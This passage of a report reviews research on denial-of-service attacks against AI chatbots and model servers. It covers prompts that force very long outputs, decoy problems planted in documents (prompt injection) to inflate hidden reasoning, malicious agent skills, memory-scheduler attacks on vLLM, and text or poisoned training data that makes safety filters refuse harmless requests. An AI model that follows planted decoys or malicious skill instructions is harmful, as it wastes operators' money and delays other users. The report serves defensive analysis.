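In late 2025, Manu, Guo and colleagues published a benchmark for this kind of attack in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*. They scored each answer by dividing its length in tokens by the size of the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model is designed to handle at once. A score of 2 means that the answer was twice as long as the window.

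Their first method, EOGen, evolves prompts of three to seven English words in much the same way as the search for sponge examples. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, these prompts scored an average of 1.39, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions and 0.96 for an outright request to write endlessly. But random words did about as well as EOGen on the other two models. On a DeepSeek coding model, EOGen scored 0.49 and random words 0.50. The paper says EOGen beat every baseline on all the models, but the DeepSeek result contradicts this.

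The second method, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network to write the opening words of a prompt, and it was considerably stronger than the first. Phi-3's average answer rose from 2,687 tokens to 11,061, and 46% of its answers reached the maximum of 16,384. Answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model stayed shorter, rising from an average of 369 tokens to 2,055, and none reached the maximum. Unlike ThinkTrap's prompts, RL-GOAL's sometimes transferred well between models. Manu and colleagues had trained the network against a Llama model, but its prompts also worked on Phi-3.

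These figures are hard to apply to an institution's chatbot. Manu and colleagues tested only small models that were already old, none with 30 billion parameters or more. They also let the models write far beyond their context windows. On a service that stops an answer when the window is full, no answer could score above 1.

By July 2026, an attacker may not have needed an optimised prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalSloth*, collected ordinary-looking instructions for impractical and pointless tasks, starting with human-written examples and using several language models to generate more. These instructions consistently caused excessive output on a wide range of open and commercial models. The plain requests that produced fewer than 2,000 tokens on average in 2024 were similar, so the difference probably reflects newer models' greater ability and tendency to write at length,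 although the two sets of instructions were not the same.

Chen and colleagues also found that jailbreak techniques made the instructions more effective. A model may refuse an absurdly long task, and a jailbreak can overcome that refusal like any other. An institution that treats jailbreaks only as a risk to the content of answers could therefore overlook their effect on its computing capacity.

These requests are difficult to filter because they use ordinary wording. A check for garbled text can find some of the stranger optimised prompts, but Dong and colleagues found that it also blocked an unacceptable number of legitimate messages. A pointless request in good English is even harder to recognise, since a student might have a real reason to ask a university's chatbot for several hundred practice questions.

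## Needless reasoning and tool use: ReasoningBomb, OverThink and looping agents

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a one-line answer, and the user may see little or none of it. An attacker can therefore use up computation without producing a suspiciously long answer, such as several hundred practice questions.

The model writes its reasoning token by token, with no length fixed in advance, and starts its answer only after it produces a marker that ends the reasoning. How soon this happens depends on the question, but not always sensibly. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of resource threats that reasoning models may reason at length and repetitively about a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

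Providers bill for reasoning tokens even when they hide them. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink* that two identical answers from the same model can therefore differ greatly in cost, and that users and even some developers cannot see why. People are also poor judges of which questions are expensive. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a simple Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check and redo.

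### ReasoningBomb's three properties

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write short puzzles that trigger very long reasoning. They argue that a practical attack of this kind needs amplification, stealthiness and optimizability.

Amplification is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, divided by the number in the prompt. The idea comes from network attacks, in which a small request triggers a much larger reply. It fits chatbots less well because subscriptions usually limit the number of requests, not their length. One version of ReasoningBomb used prompts of about 60 tokens and had an amplification of 287. Another used prompts of about 180 tokens and had an amplification of 104, but its responses were longer on average (18,759 tokens against 17,096), so it would cost the provider more.

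Stealthiness means that the prompt and the model's reasoning both look like ordinary text. Liu and colleagues tried to detect the attack with a filter for improbable wording and with GPT-4o, which judged the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together, these checks flagged every prompt from Engorgio and AutoDoS but only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's, barely more than the 1.1% of genuine competition maths problems they flagged by mistake.

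Optimizability means that the search for better prompts does not slow down as it succeeds. ThinkTrap measures real answers, so its best prompts take the longest to test. When Liu and colleagues timed this kind of testing, the time per prompt rose from 23 seconds to 191 as the prompts improved. This property does not seem strictly necessary, since ThinkTrap's searches finished in under an hour when answers were capped. But quick tests make it practical to train a model over many attempts.

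### How the puzzle generator learns

Liu and colleagues predicted the length of a model's reasoning instead of waiting for the model to finish. They ran about 1,000 puzzles on an open DeepSeek model and recorded how much it wrote for each. They then trained a small network to estimate this length from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given two new puzzles, the network picked the one with the longer reasoning about 71% of the time.

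Liu and colleagues built the puzzle generator from an 8-billion-parameter open model, which they first trained on 100 examples to keep within a length limit. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Puzzles scored well if they were predicted to produce long reasoning and if they differed from one another, and the training penalised the generator for drifting from the original model's language. Without the reward for variety, the generator produced almost the same puzzle every time.

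### Results on ten models

The tests covered seven open models, two of which were not reasoning models, and three commercial ones. The table gives average response lengths in tokens, including any reasoning, for the version with prompts of about 180 tokens.

| Model | Short factual questions | Competition maths | Puzzles from an untrained generator | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 20,465 | 24,701 |
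| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,400 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 15,949 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 791 | 18,136 | 15,721 | 21,538 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 13,904 | 18,759 |

The untrained generator is the same small model with its reasoning switched off, prompted to write difficult puzzles. It achieved about three-quarters of ReasoningBomb's average effect, so an attacker could do considerable harm without training a generator. The two open models without a reasoning stage wrote far less, at 4,148 and 2,688 tokens.

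The results on commercial services are less certain because Liu and colleagues used only a tenth of their prompts, or 15 puzzles, to limit the load on those services. AutoDoS drew longer responses than ReasoningBomb from Claude and GPT-5, though the AutoDoS prompts were much longer and easier to detect.

### Why one malicious request can equal sixteen ordinary ones

Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight A100 graphics processors to estimate the effect on other users. They mixed ReasoningBomb prompts with short factual questions and varied the maximum response length. When 10% of requests were malicious and the maximum was about 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time.

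Suppose an ordinary request takes 1 unit of time and a malicious one takes r units. The malicious share of the time is then

0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9) = 0.643

which gives r ≈ 16. The same calculation for the other caps gives the last column below.

| Cap on each response | Computing time taken by the malicious 10% | Ordinary requests served per minute, before and during the attack | Cost of a malicious request relative to an ordinary one |
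|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 27.4% | 9.65 → 6.90 | 3.4 |
| 8,192 tokens | 43.0% | 8.69 → 5.73 | 6.8 |
| 16,384 tokens | 57.2% | 7.89 → 4.36 | 12 |
| 32,768 tokens | 64.3% | 8.52 → 4.28 | 16 |

The multiple of 16 is approximate. The simulation drew on ten malicious prompts, and the result with 1% malicious traffic implies a multiple of about 26. The throughput figures imply that ordinary requests took about 7 seconds each before the attack but 5 during it, presumably because the mix of questions changed. Using 7 seconds instead of 5 would reduce the multiple from 16 to between 11 and 12.

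The simulated server also handled one request at a time, in order of arrival. With continuous batching, a long request would not block the others, so ordinary users would probably be affected less. The comparison with short factual questions suits a benefits office reasonably well. At a university where students ask for help with difficult mathematics, ordinary requests would need more computation, so the multiple between attack requests and ordinary ones would be smaller.

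### OverThink: extra work hidden in a document

In ReasoningBomb the user is the attacker, but in OverThink the attacker is a third party who plants a decoy, a harmless but laborious problem, in a web page or document that the model is likely to read. When an innocent user asks an ordinary question, the model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning before answering. In the benefits office, the landlord's letter could contain a decoy, and the claimant who uploaded it would notice only a longer wait.

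OverThink is a prompt injection designed to make a model use more tokens without changing its answer. In one example, a model normally used 384 tokens to answer a question about the first human landing on Mars. When the accompanying article contained a decoy, the model used 10,624 tokens and still correctly replied that nobody had landed there.

Kumar and colleagues tested a general-purpose decoy on nine models. The table shows four of them, with results before and after the attack.

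| Model | Questions on a long article: reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Questions on a short passage: reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |

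The paper's largest increase, 46-fold, was for o1 on short passages. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning in both tests, so the multiple is higher for short passages mainly because those questions needed so little reasoning without the decoy.

Answers usually stayed correct, but Grok's accuracy on short passages fell from 100% to 90%. On murder-mystery puzzles, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini's rose from 58% to 66%. That set had only 50 puzzles, so much of both changes could be chance.

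Newer models were no more resistant. Under the attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7. Three products for detecting unsafe prompts or prompt injections also failed to flag the decoys, which contain nothing harmful.

Kumar and colleagues gave the model the altered article directly, but a real attacker must also get the system to retrieve it. *CODE* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for leaving out this step and instead poisons the collection of documents a system searches. GOV.UK Chat would be a difficult target because it searches only official guidance. A chatbot that searches the open web or accepts uploaded letters is much easier to target.

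Each team found the other's method weaker than its own. In Kumar and colleagues' test, ReasoningBomb increased o1's reasoning by only 12%. In Liu and colleagues' test, OverThink produced an average of 7,928 tokens, less than half as many as ReasoningBomb. The attacks' different settings probably explain much of this, because ReasoningBomb's puzzles work as direct questions, while OverThink's decoys are meant to accompany someone else's question.

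### Agents that keep calling a tool

An agent is a model that carries out a task in repeated steps, calling tools and reading the results. Each step is a separate call to the model, so a cap on the length of each answer does not cap the total for the task. If each answer can have up to M tokens and the agent takes n steps, the total can reach n × M tokens.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a malicious tool. The tool requires a long piece of filler text at each of several supposed verification stages. It returns the real result only after the last stage, so the user still gets a correct answer.

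In a simulator, this raised one Llama model's output from an average of 260 tokens per query to 81,830, about five times the cap on a single answer. The model completed the task 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.1% without the attack. Across six models and two sets of tasks, output rose 66-fold to 658-fold.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried the same idea on a real agent and found much smaller increases. They installed a malicious "skill" on their own copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ran the assistant with three commercially available models. Skills are add-ons made of written instructions and code. The costs below are for one request.

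| Model | Ordinary request | Lightest attack | Heaviest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.081 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.022 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $0.800 | $1.011, without the expected result |

The agents could run code, so they often wrote a short script to produce the filler instead of generating it token by token. Most of the extra cost came from input tokens. At every step, an agent sends the model its instructions, its list of skills and the growing history of the task. In the heaviest attack, Gemini generated 1,273 tokens but took in 218,697. About nine-tenths of the input came from a cache, and providers may charge less for cached tokens. Dong, Lu and colleagues used full list prices, so their dollar figures are upper limits.

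A user might notice the attack. One Gemini run took 56 seconds longer than normal and made six extra tool calls, which a chat window may display. If the agent is scheduled to run overnight, the only signs may be in the logs and the bill.

Decoys also work on agents that write software. When Kumar and colleagues put them in skill files, reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in the open-source agent OpenCode. The finished programs still passed all their tests, so checking the result would not have revealed the attack.

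*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that attackers have already used prompt injection to make OpenClaw fetch large web pages repeatedly, exhausting other people's usage quotas. It also reports that routine tasks can run up large costs without an attacker if an agent keeps processing big files and has no per-task limit. An institution that receives an unexpected bill may therefore struggle to tell whether an attack or a fault caused it.

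### How the extra work becomes a bill

Under per-token billing, all three kinds of induced work can be used for denial of wallet. The table gives estimated costs for 10,000 requests. The GPT-5 rows include only output tokens, priced at the $10 per million that Kumar and colleagues list. The OpenClaw rows use the costs per request that Dong, Lu and colleagues measured.

| Attack | Ordinary cost | Cost under attack | Who sends the requests |
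|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb on GPT-5 | $123 | $678 | The attacker |
| OverThink on GPT-5, long articles | $60 | $365 | Innocent users |
| Malicious skill on Gemini 2.5 Pro, heaviest attack | $193 | $2,861 | Innocent users |
| Malicious skill on Claude Sonnet 4.6, lightest attack | $1,869 | $7,995 | Innocent users |

A rate limit slows ReasoningBomb down because the attacker has to send every request. OverThink is harder to limit this way because the attacker plants the decoy once, and the requests then come from other users, none of whom sends an unusual number. The bill grows with the number of users whose questions lead the model to the decoy.

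The cost depends as much on the model's price as on the length of its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues list Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens, so its 3,900 reasoning tokens per question would cost about 20 cents, or $1,950 for 10,000 questions.

As with ThinkTrap, the institution receives these bills only if it pays by use. Staff with fixed-price accounts may instead reach their usage limits sooner.

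### What a reasoning budget costs in accuracy

A reasoning budget limits how much reasoning a model may do. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a malicious request cost as much as 16 ordinary ones when responses were capped at about 32,000 tokens, but only about three when the cap was lowered to about 4,000. Responses to short factual questions averaged only 1,158 tokens, so a benefits office could probably accept the lower cap. Responses to competition maths problems averaged 11,926, so a university's AI maths tutor would often run out of tokens. Because the model reasons before it answers, the student might then get no answer, and the university would still pay for the reasoning.

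A gentler method is to ask the model to reason concisely. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that one such instruction shortened responses by about 48% with negligible loss of accuracy outside mathematics. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but according to the survey, researchers have yet to establish whether these methods resist ReasoningBomb, ThinkTrap and OverThink.

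*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy when the input contains distractions or misleading patterns. A reasoning budget might therefore save money on easy questions without making the answers worse, but the same budget would harm answers to hard ones.

The survey therefore favors budgets that adapt to the difficulty of each question. However, a decoy can make an easy question look difficult if the system estimates difficulty from everything the model reads. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating difficulty from the user's question alone. This should help against OverThink but not against ReasoningBomb, where the question itself is the attack.

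For agents, the token budget has to cover the whole task, including what the model reads. *OTora* (2026), which studies attacks on agents' reasoning and tool use, warns that tight limits cut off legitimate long tasks, while loose ones miss attacks that spread the work over many steps. In the OpenClaw results of Dong, Lu and colleagues, an ordinary request on Claude used about 61,000 input tokens, and the malicious skill raised this to at least 229,000. A limit of 150,000 would have stopped the attack at all three strengths on Claude, but on Gemini and DeepSeek it would have missed four of the six combinations of model and strength.

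## Attacks on the shared scheduler and memory of a model server

A very long answer costs somebody money, but it slows other users down only if their requests have to wait for it. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that requests mostly don't have to wait on modern serving software. They tested answer-lengthening attacks on vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, and concluded that these attacks do little harm to other users. They then designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which targets the KV cache memory and the scheduler that all users of a server share. The scheduler decides which requests run and which wait.

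### Why a long answer need not delay anyone else

The argument depends on continuous batching, which lets a server start a new request as soon as another finishes. If a server processes 16 requests at once, one very long answer may take up one place for several minutes, but the other 15 open up as shorter requests finish, so a new user doesn't have to wait for the long answer to end. Wang and colleagues estimate the extra delay as roughly one-sixteenth of the time the server needs to read the attacker's prompt. If reading it takes 100 milliseconds, other users wait about 6 milliseconds longer, however long the answer is.

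To check this, they ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one Nvidia L40S card with 48 gigabytes of memory. They allowed 16 requests at a time and replaced a growing share of the ordinary requests with malicious ones. Ordinary users' wait for their first token often barely changed, even when a large part of the traffic was malicious. By contrast, the four-card server that ThinkTrap overwhelmed ran research software, not a dedicated engine like vLLM.

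The estimate holds only while the server has spare places and spare memory, and Fill and Squeeze works by using up the memory.

### A toy server with ten blocks of memory

If a server's memory is divided into ten blocks, and an ordinary question to the benefits office's chatbot needs one block for ten seconds, the server can handle ten such questions at once. If a long answer to an attacker stayed within one block, the other nine would keep being freed for new requests. A claimant who arrived when all ten were busy would wait about a second.

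But the KV cache grows with every token, so a long answer needs more and more blocks. Suppose the attacker sends three requests and each grows to three blocks. Whenever an ordinary request finishes, the growing answers take over its blocks. They soon hold nine blocks, leaving one free.

The next person in the queue has uploaded a long letter that needs two blocks, so the server can't start his request. Behind him is the claimant, whose one-line question would fit in the free block, but the server admits requests strictly in order of arrival, so she has to wait until his request starts. If the attacker's answers have two minutes left to run, she may wait two minutes for the first word of a ten-second answer. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking, and the "fill" part of the attack is meant to cause it.

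Now suppose she gets in, and all ten blocks are in use when one of the attacker's answers needs another. To free memory, vLLM by default suspends the request it admitted most recently, which is hers, and her answer stops in the middle of a sentence. According to vLLM's guide *Optimization and Tuning*, the server recomputes a suspended request once there is enough space. It has to process her question and her half-finished answer again before it can write anything new. In the "squeeze", the attacker keeps the memory almost full so that a few more tokens can trigger another suspension.

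The attacker pays for those few tokens, while the server repeats all the work on the suspended request. For very long requests, the most compute-intensive part of that work grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length can quadruple it. Wang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because newer techniques reduce the computation. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such technique, which copies evicted cache data to ordinary memory or storage so that the server can reload it instead of computing it again. This could reduce the work caused by a suspension, though the claimant would still have to wait for space.

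An outside attacker can't see how full the server's memory is, but can estimate it from the pauses between tokens in the answers they receive. Each decode step reads the caches of all running requests, so the pauses lengthen as memory fills. On their own server, Wang and colleagues could identify which of ten bands memory use fell into with 87% accuracy. With an industry partner's help, they also tested this method on a commercial deployment of a much larger model, without attacking it. Accuracy was 77% with one copy of the model and 68% when a gateway alternated between two copies.

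Timing was important. In one set of tests on Qwen, the complete attack made ordinary users wait an average of 12.1 seconds for their first token. Filling alone made them wait 3.6 seconds, and squeezing alone had no effect because the memory never filled up. When the attacker never paused, the wait was only 0.8 seconds because the server often suspended the attacker's own requests.

### Measured delays and the attacker's cost

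In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked three open models on vLLM 0.11.2 with default settings on one L40S card. They compared Fill and Squeeze with Engorgio and two other earlier methods: LoopLLM, which pushes a model into repeating itself, and ExtendAttack, which disguises parts of a question so the model has to decode them. They combined Fill and Squeeze with either plain requests for long answers or ExtendAttack's prompts.

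The table gives the average wait for the first token and the attacker's estimated cost per run at commercial token prices.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s, $1.18 | 0.13 s, $0.83 | 0.10 s, $1.17 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s, $0.80 | 3.46 s, $0.71 | 1.07 s, $1.06 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s, $0.92 | 10.55 s, $0.68 | 13.29 s, $0.85 |
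| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 s, $0.75 | 97.83 s, $0.67 | 5.31 s, $0.95 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s, $0.42 | 104.50 s, $0.46 | 16.08 s, $0.86 |

With plain requests, the average wait for an answer to begin on Gemma rose 742-fold, to 98 seconds. The multiple is so high partly because the normal wait was so short, but most people would give up on a chatbot that took this long to start. Some waits were much longer than average, and on Qwen the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. Once an answer started, it appeared at about 5 tokens a second instead of 29.

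Wang and colleagues found that users of Qwen waited longer during an attack when the ordinary traffic was brief instructions than when it was longer conversations. The average wait was 11 seconds with brief instructions and less than 3 with longer conversations. A benefits office that mostly answers one-line questions could therefore see some of the worst delays.

The abstract of the paper's first version claims slowdowns of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks. The advantage looks smaller against the strongest earlier attack on each model. The better version of Fill and Squeeze caused a wait 20 times as long as that attack did on Qwen, 10 times as long on Gemma and only 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek. On DeepSeek, ExtendAttack alone did more harm than Fill and Squeeze with plain requests.

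These results also weaken the claim that attacks on answer length hardly affect other users. ExtendAttack is not designed around the scheduler, but it raised the wait on DeepSeek from less than a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Only Engorgio consistently had no effect. Its 4,613 requests to Qwen cost about a tenth as much each as LoopLLM's, which suggests that they produced much shorter answers. If so, Engorgio's failure is weak evidence that batching protects other users from long answers. A more careful conclusion is that long answers do little harm to other users until memory runs out, but can then do a great deal of harm.

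The results also depend on the engine. On SGLang, another open-source engine, Fill and Squeeze with plain requests caused an average wait of 42 seconds on Qwen, compared with 13 for LoopLLM. But LoopLLM caused the longer wait on Gemma (267 seconds against 212), and ExtendAttack was slightly ahead on DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang reserving space for up to 4,096 future tokens per request. It can run out of space to reserve, and stop admitting requests, while some of its physical memory is still empty.

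### Which findings depend on the settings

The measured delays depend on four of the server's defaults. It admitted requests strictly in order, suspended the newest first, set no memory quota for each user and showed users the exact timing of each token. Changing any of these would weaken the attack in a different way. If the server released text in larger batches, for example, the attacker would lose the timing signal and have to send requests without knowing how full the memory was.

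Other parts of the problem would affect any shared server, because all requests compete for the same limited memory and memory bandwidth. Cheng, Lai and colleagues (2024) report in *KunServe* that even without an attacker, ordinary spikes in traffic can overload KV memory and slow responses by orders of magnitude. When Wang and colleagues replayed traffic patterns from real services, the attack cost about 40% less in busy periods because honest users were already using much of the memory.

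Spreading the model over four cards reduced the delays considerably, and with eight cards the attack no longer worked. However, the researchers kept the strength of the attack fixed, so an attacker willing to spend more might still succeed. They ran all their active attacks on a single eight-card machine. That is a plausible size for a hospital or university, but the results can't be extended to a large provider with thousands of cards.

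One model, Llama 3.1, resisted the attack because its answers stayed short. It can handle about 128,000 tokens, but Wang and colleagues report that in their test it was limited to 8,192 for prompt and answer together and tended to finish early. Ordinary users waited 127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without it. Wang and colleagues doubt that length limits are a lasting solution, since many applications need far longer texts. The objection is reasonable for a hospital that summarises long patient files, but much less so for an office that answers short questions about benefits.

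### Fair scheduling, memory quotas and separate pools

The simplest change to the toy server would be to let the claimant take the free block while the man with the long letter waits. This would end the head-of-line blocking. But if short questions kept arriving, the long letter might never be processed, and an attacker could send short requests to take up the free blocks.

Fair scheduling is a more general solution. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) notes that serving systems typically used first-come-first-served order and proposes a Virtual Token Counter instead. The server counts the tokens it has processed for each user and gives the next place to the user with the lowest count. The attacker's long answers would soon push his count far above the claimant's, so her request would be served before his next one.

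A token count is only a rough measure of the load on the server, though. *Equinox* (2025) argues that users with equal token counts can consume very different amounts of computing, and proposes separate counts for fairness to users and for resource use. Fair admission also does nothing about memory that running requests already hold, so answers could still appear slowly. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) addresses this delay more directly with FairInference, a scheduler designed to keep the delay to every token within a fixed limit relative to what the user would get on a dedicated server.

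A memory quota would stop the attacker from filling the server. If nobody could hold more than three of the ten blocks, seven would remain for everyone else. The quota has to apply to a person or an organisation, not an account, because someone with four accounts could otherwise hold all ten blocks. A hospital with staff logins can do this fairly easily, but the operator of an anonymous public chatbot usually can't.

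Strict quotas also waste memory when the server is quiet. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) describes a compromise called PrefixShield for the cache that stores processed prompts for reuse. PrefixShield counts the pressure each group of users puts on the shared memory against that group, but lets groups borrow idle space. It doesn't deal with attackers who can create unlimited new groups.

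The institution could also split the toy server into two pools, with five blocks for the public and five for staff. An attack through the public chatbot would then leave staff unaffected, but neither group could use the other's empty blocks. Mohan, Kwatra and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of running separate servers for interactive and background work as an inefficient use of hardware. A hospital might reasonably accept some waste to keep clinicians' requests separate from the public's.

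Wang and colleagues discuss skip-ahead admission, fair queuing and quotas, but do not measure how well these changes work against Fill and Squeeze. They base their case on how the scheduler operates, and an attacker might adapt to the changes.

Quotas must also fit the servers' capacity. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) studies gateways, which distribute requests among several model servers and temporarily stop using a server that has reached its limit. In one test with simulated servers, two customers could each send 15 requests a minute, but the main group of servers accepted only 12. After one customer sent 14 requests, which was within its quota, the gateway sent the other customer's only request to Europe instead of the United States. For a public body, this could break a rule about where it may process personal data. In tests with real vLLM servers, the attack could also make the gateway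 deny other customers' requests.

### Flaws that let one request stop a server

An attacker doesn't need to manage the server's memory so carefully if the software has a suitable bug. vLLM lets the calling program ask for several alternative answers to one prompt, and until 2026 it set no upper limit on the number. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, anyone who could reach the server could send one request for an enormous number of answers, without logging in. The server would stop responding and then crash as it ran out of memory. The flaw affected versions from 0.1.0 until the developers fixed it in 0.19.0, and OSV published the entry on 6 April 2026.

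None of the scheduling changes would have helped, because the server created millions of copies of the request before the scheduler received it. A limit on the number of requests would not have helped either. Those affected, according to the project's advisory in OSV, *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, include any organisation with a public-facing vLLM server and services that pass requests on to vLLM without rate limits or strict checks on their contents.

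After upgrading, the operator still had to choose a limit on the number of answers per request. The current default is 16,384, but *Security*, vLLM's security guide, suggests a value such as 64 or 128 for public services. A benefits chatbot shows the claimant only one answer, so its operator could probably set the limit even lower.

Version 0.19.0 had another flaw. According to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, a logged-in client could put any number of prompts into one request, which could exhaust the server's processor time, memory and request slots. The developers fixed this in 0.26.0, so an institution that had upgraded to 0.19.0 because of the earlier flaw needed to upgrade again.

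Requiring a login offers limited protection in a public chatbot, because the client that logs in to vLLM is usually the institution's own web application, which forwards questions from strangers. Whether a stranger could have triggered the flaw would depend on how carefully the application checked what it forwarded. The vLLM project also warns that its optional access key leaves some server functions unprotected, including some that can pause the server. It recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program in front of the server that forwards only approved types of request.

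More flaws of this kind seem likely. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, argue that many of the most worrying failures come from the serving software, whose shared caches, batching and scheduling interact in ways that appear only under realistic use. An institution that rents a model leaves security updates to its provider. A hospital that runs vLLM itself has to notice each advisory, test the new version and install it, possibly interrupting a service that clinicians are using. The hospital may have good reasons to wait for a quiet weekend, but attackers can read the advisory the day it comes out.

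## Safety filters made to block legitimate users

Attackers can deny service by using up a server's capacity with long answers, needless reasoning or a full KV cache. They can also deny service on a server with plenty of capacity by making its safety classifier block harmless requests. This attack exploits the classifier's false positives rather than the false negatives that jailbreaks exploit.

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), which appeared in 2024, seems to have been the first paper to describe this reversal for safety filters in general. Slightly earlier, *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) described a narrower version, showing that one planted "blocker" document could make a chatbot that searches a document collection refuse a particular question.

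### What the attacker needs

An attacker who wants to block other people's requests can't choose their wording. But client software usually adds a fixed piece of text, called a template, to whatever the user types, and the attacker can change either that template or the filter.

| Attack | Access to the template | Access to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text, filter's parameters known | Must alter it | Can read the parameters, as with any open model |
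| Inserted text, parameters hidden | Must alter it | Can send test requests and see the replies |
| Poisoned training data | None | Can add examples to the data used for further training |
| Poisoned training data with a trigger | Must add the trigger | Can add examples to the data used for further training |

An attacker could alter a template by exploiting a software flaw that lets them write files, or publish a helpful-looking template and wait for people to copy it. An insider, an outside company hired to train the model, or someone who offers a dataset for download could poison the training data.

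Zhang, Xiong and Mao call the inserted text a prompt injection. Unlike the hidden instructions in a landlord's letter, it works if the filter flags it as dangerous, whether or not a model follows it.

### A few dozen characters in a template

The search for such text starts with an openly harmful request that the filter would block, attached to a dozen harmless ones. A program then replaces and deletes words, favouring versions that still trigger the filter but are shorter and less obviously harmful. If the attacker has the filter's parameters, the program chooses replacements using the same gradient calculation as GCG. The search produces a short string of fragments with no clear meaning. On one filter, the strings averaged 179 characters with GCG alone and 40 with the full method.

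The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, and Vicuna, an open chat model that refuses requests itself. The harmless requests included general questions, programming, mathematics and logic. The table shows the share of these requests that were blocked, with the average length of the inserted text in brackets.

| Filter | Text at the end, any characters | Text at the end, English words with toxic ones banned | Text at a random position, any characters |
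|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% (42) | 81.3% (55) | 53.5% (52) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% (35) | 97.8% (55) | 79.6% (56) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% (40) | 97.6% (49) | 83.5% (37) |
| Vicuna | 99.9% (28) | 98.1% (35) | 94.3% (28) |

According to the paper's abstract, "seemingly safe" text of about 30 characters blocks over 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3. That result comes from a setting that allowed toxic words, and the printed example includes the name of a violent crime, which anyone reading the template would probably notice. The results with toxic words banned are a better test of stealth. On Llama Guard 3, the ban made the text about 20 characters longer but hardly reduced its effect.

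Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. The attack's average success rate across all seven settings tested rose from about 76% on the first version to 93% on the third. Short requests were easier to block than long ones, which puts services that mostly receive one-line questions at greater risk.

Attackers who could not read the model's parameters did less well. They caused Llama Guard 3 to block 85% of legitimate requests, GPT-3.5 to block 53% and GPT-4o to block 16%. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, but GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it is a reasoning model, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not write out long working before it answers. The results suggest that institutions running small open filters are more exposed than those relying on large commercial models.

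Safety training may explain why so little text is enough. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless cues can become tied to refusal during that training. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found something similar in prompt-injection detectors, which scored some harmless texts about security as almost certain attacks. When set to perform well overall, every design it tested wrongly flagged well over 10% of difficult harmless texts. The paper hypothesizes that the detectors respond more to vocabulary and structure than to meaning.

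Zhang, Xiong and Mao also tried two existing defences. One randomly changes each request to try to disrupt the inserted text, and the other adds text optimised to counteract it. The paper's wording is unclear, but the attack apparently still made the filter block at least 40% of harmless requests. With the added text or one form of the random changes, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even when there was no attack.

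### Poisoned training data

To test the second route, the researchers wrote examples in which a model refuses a safe question, then trained OpenAI's models on them through the company's own training service. Ten examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3%.

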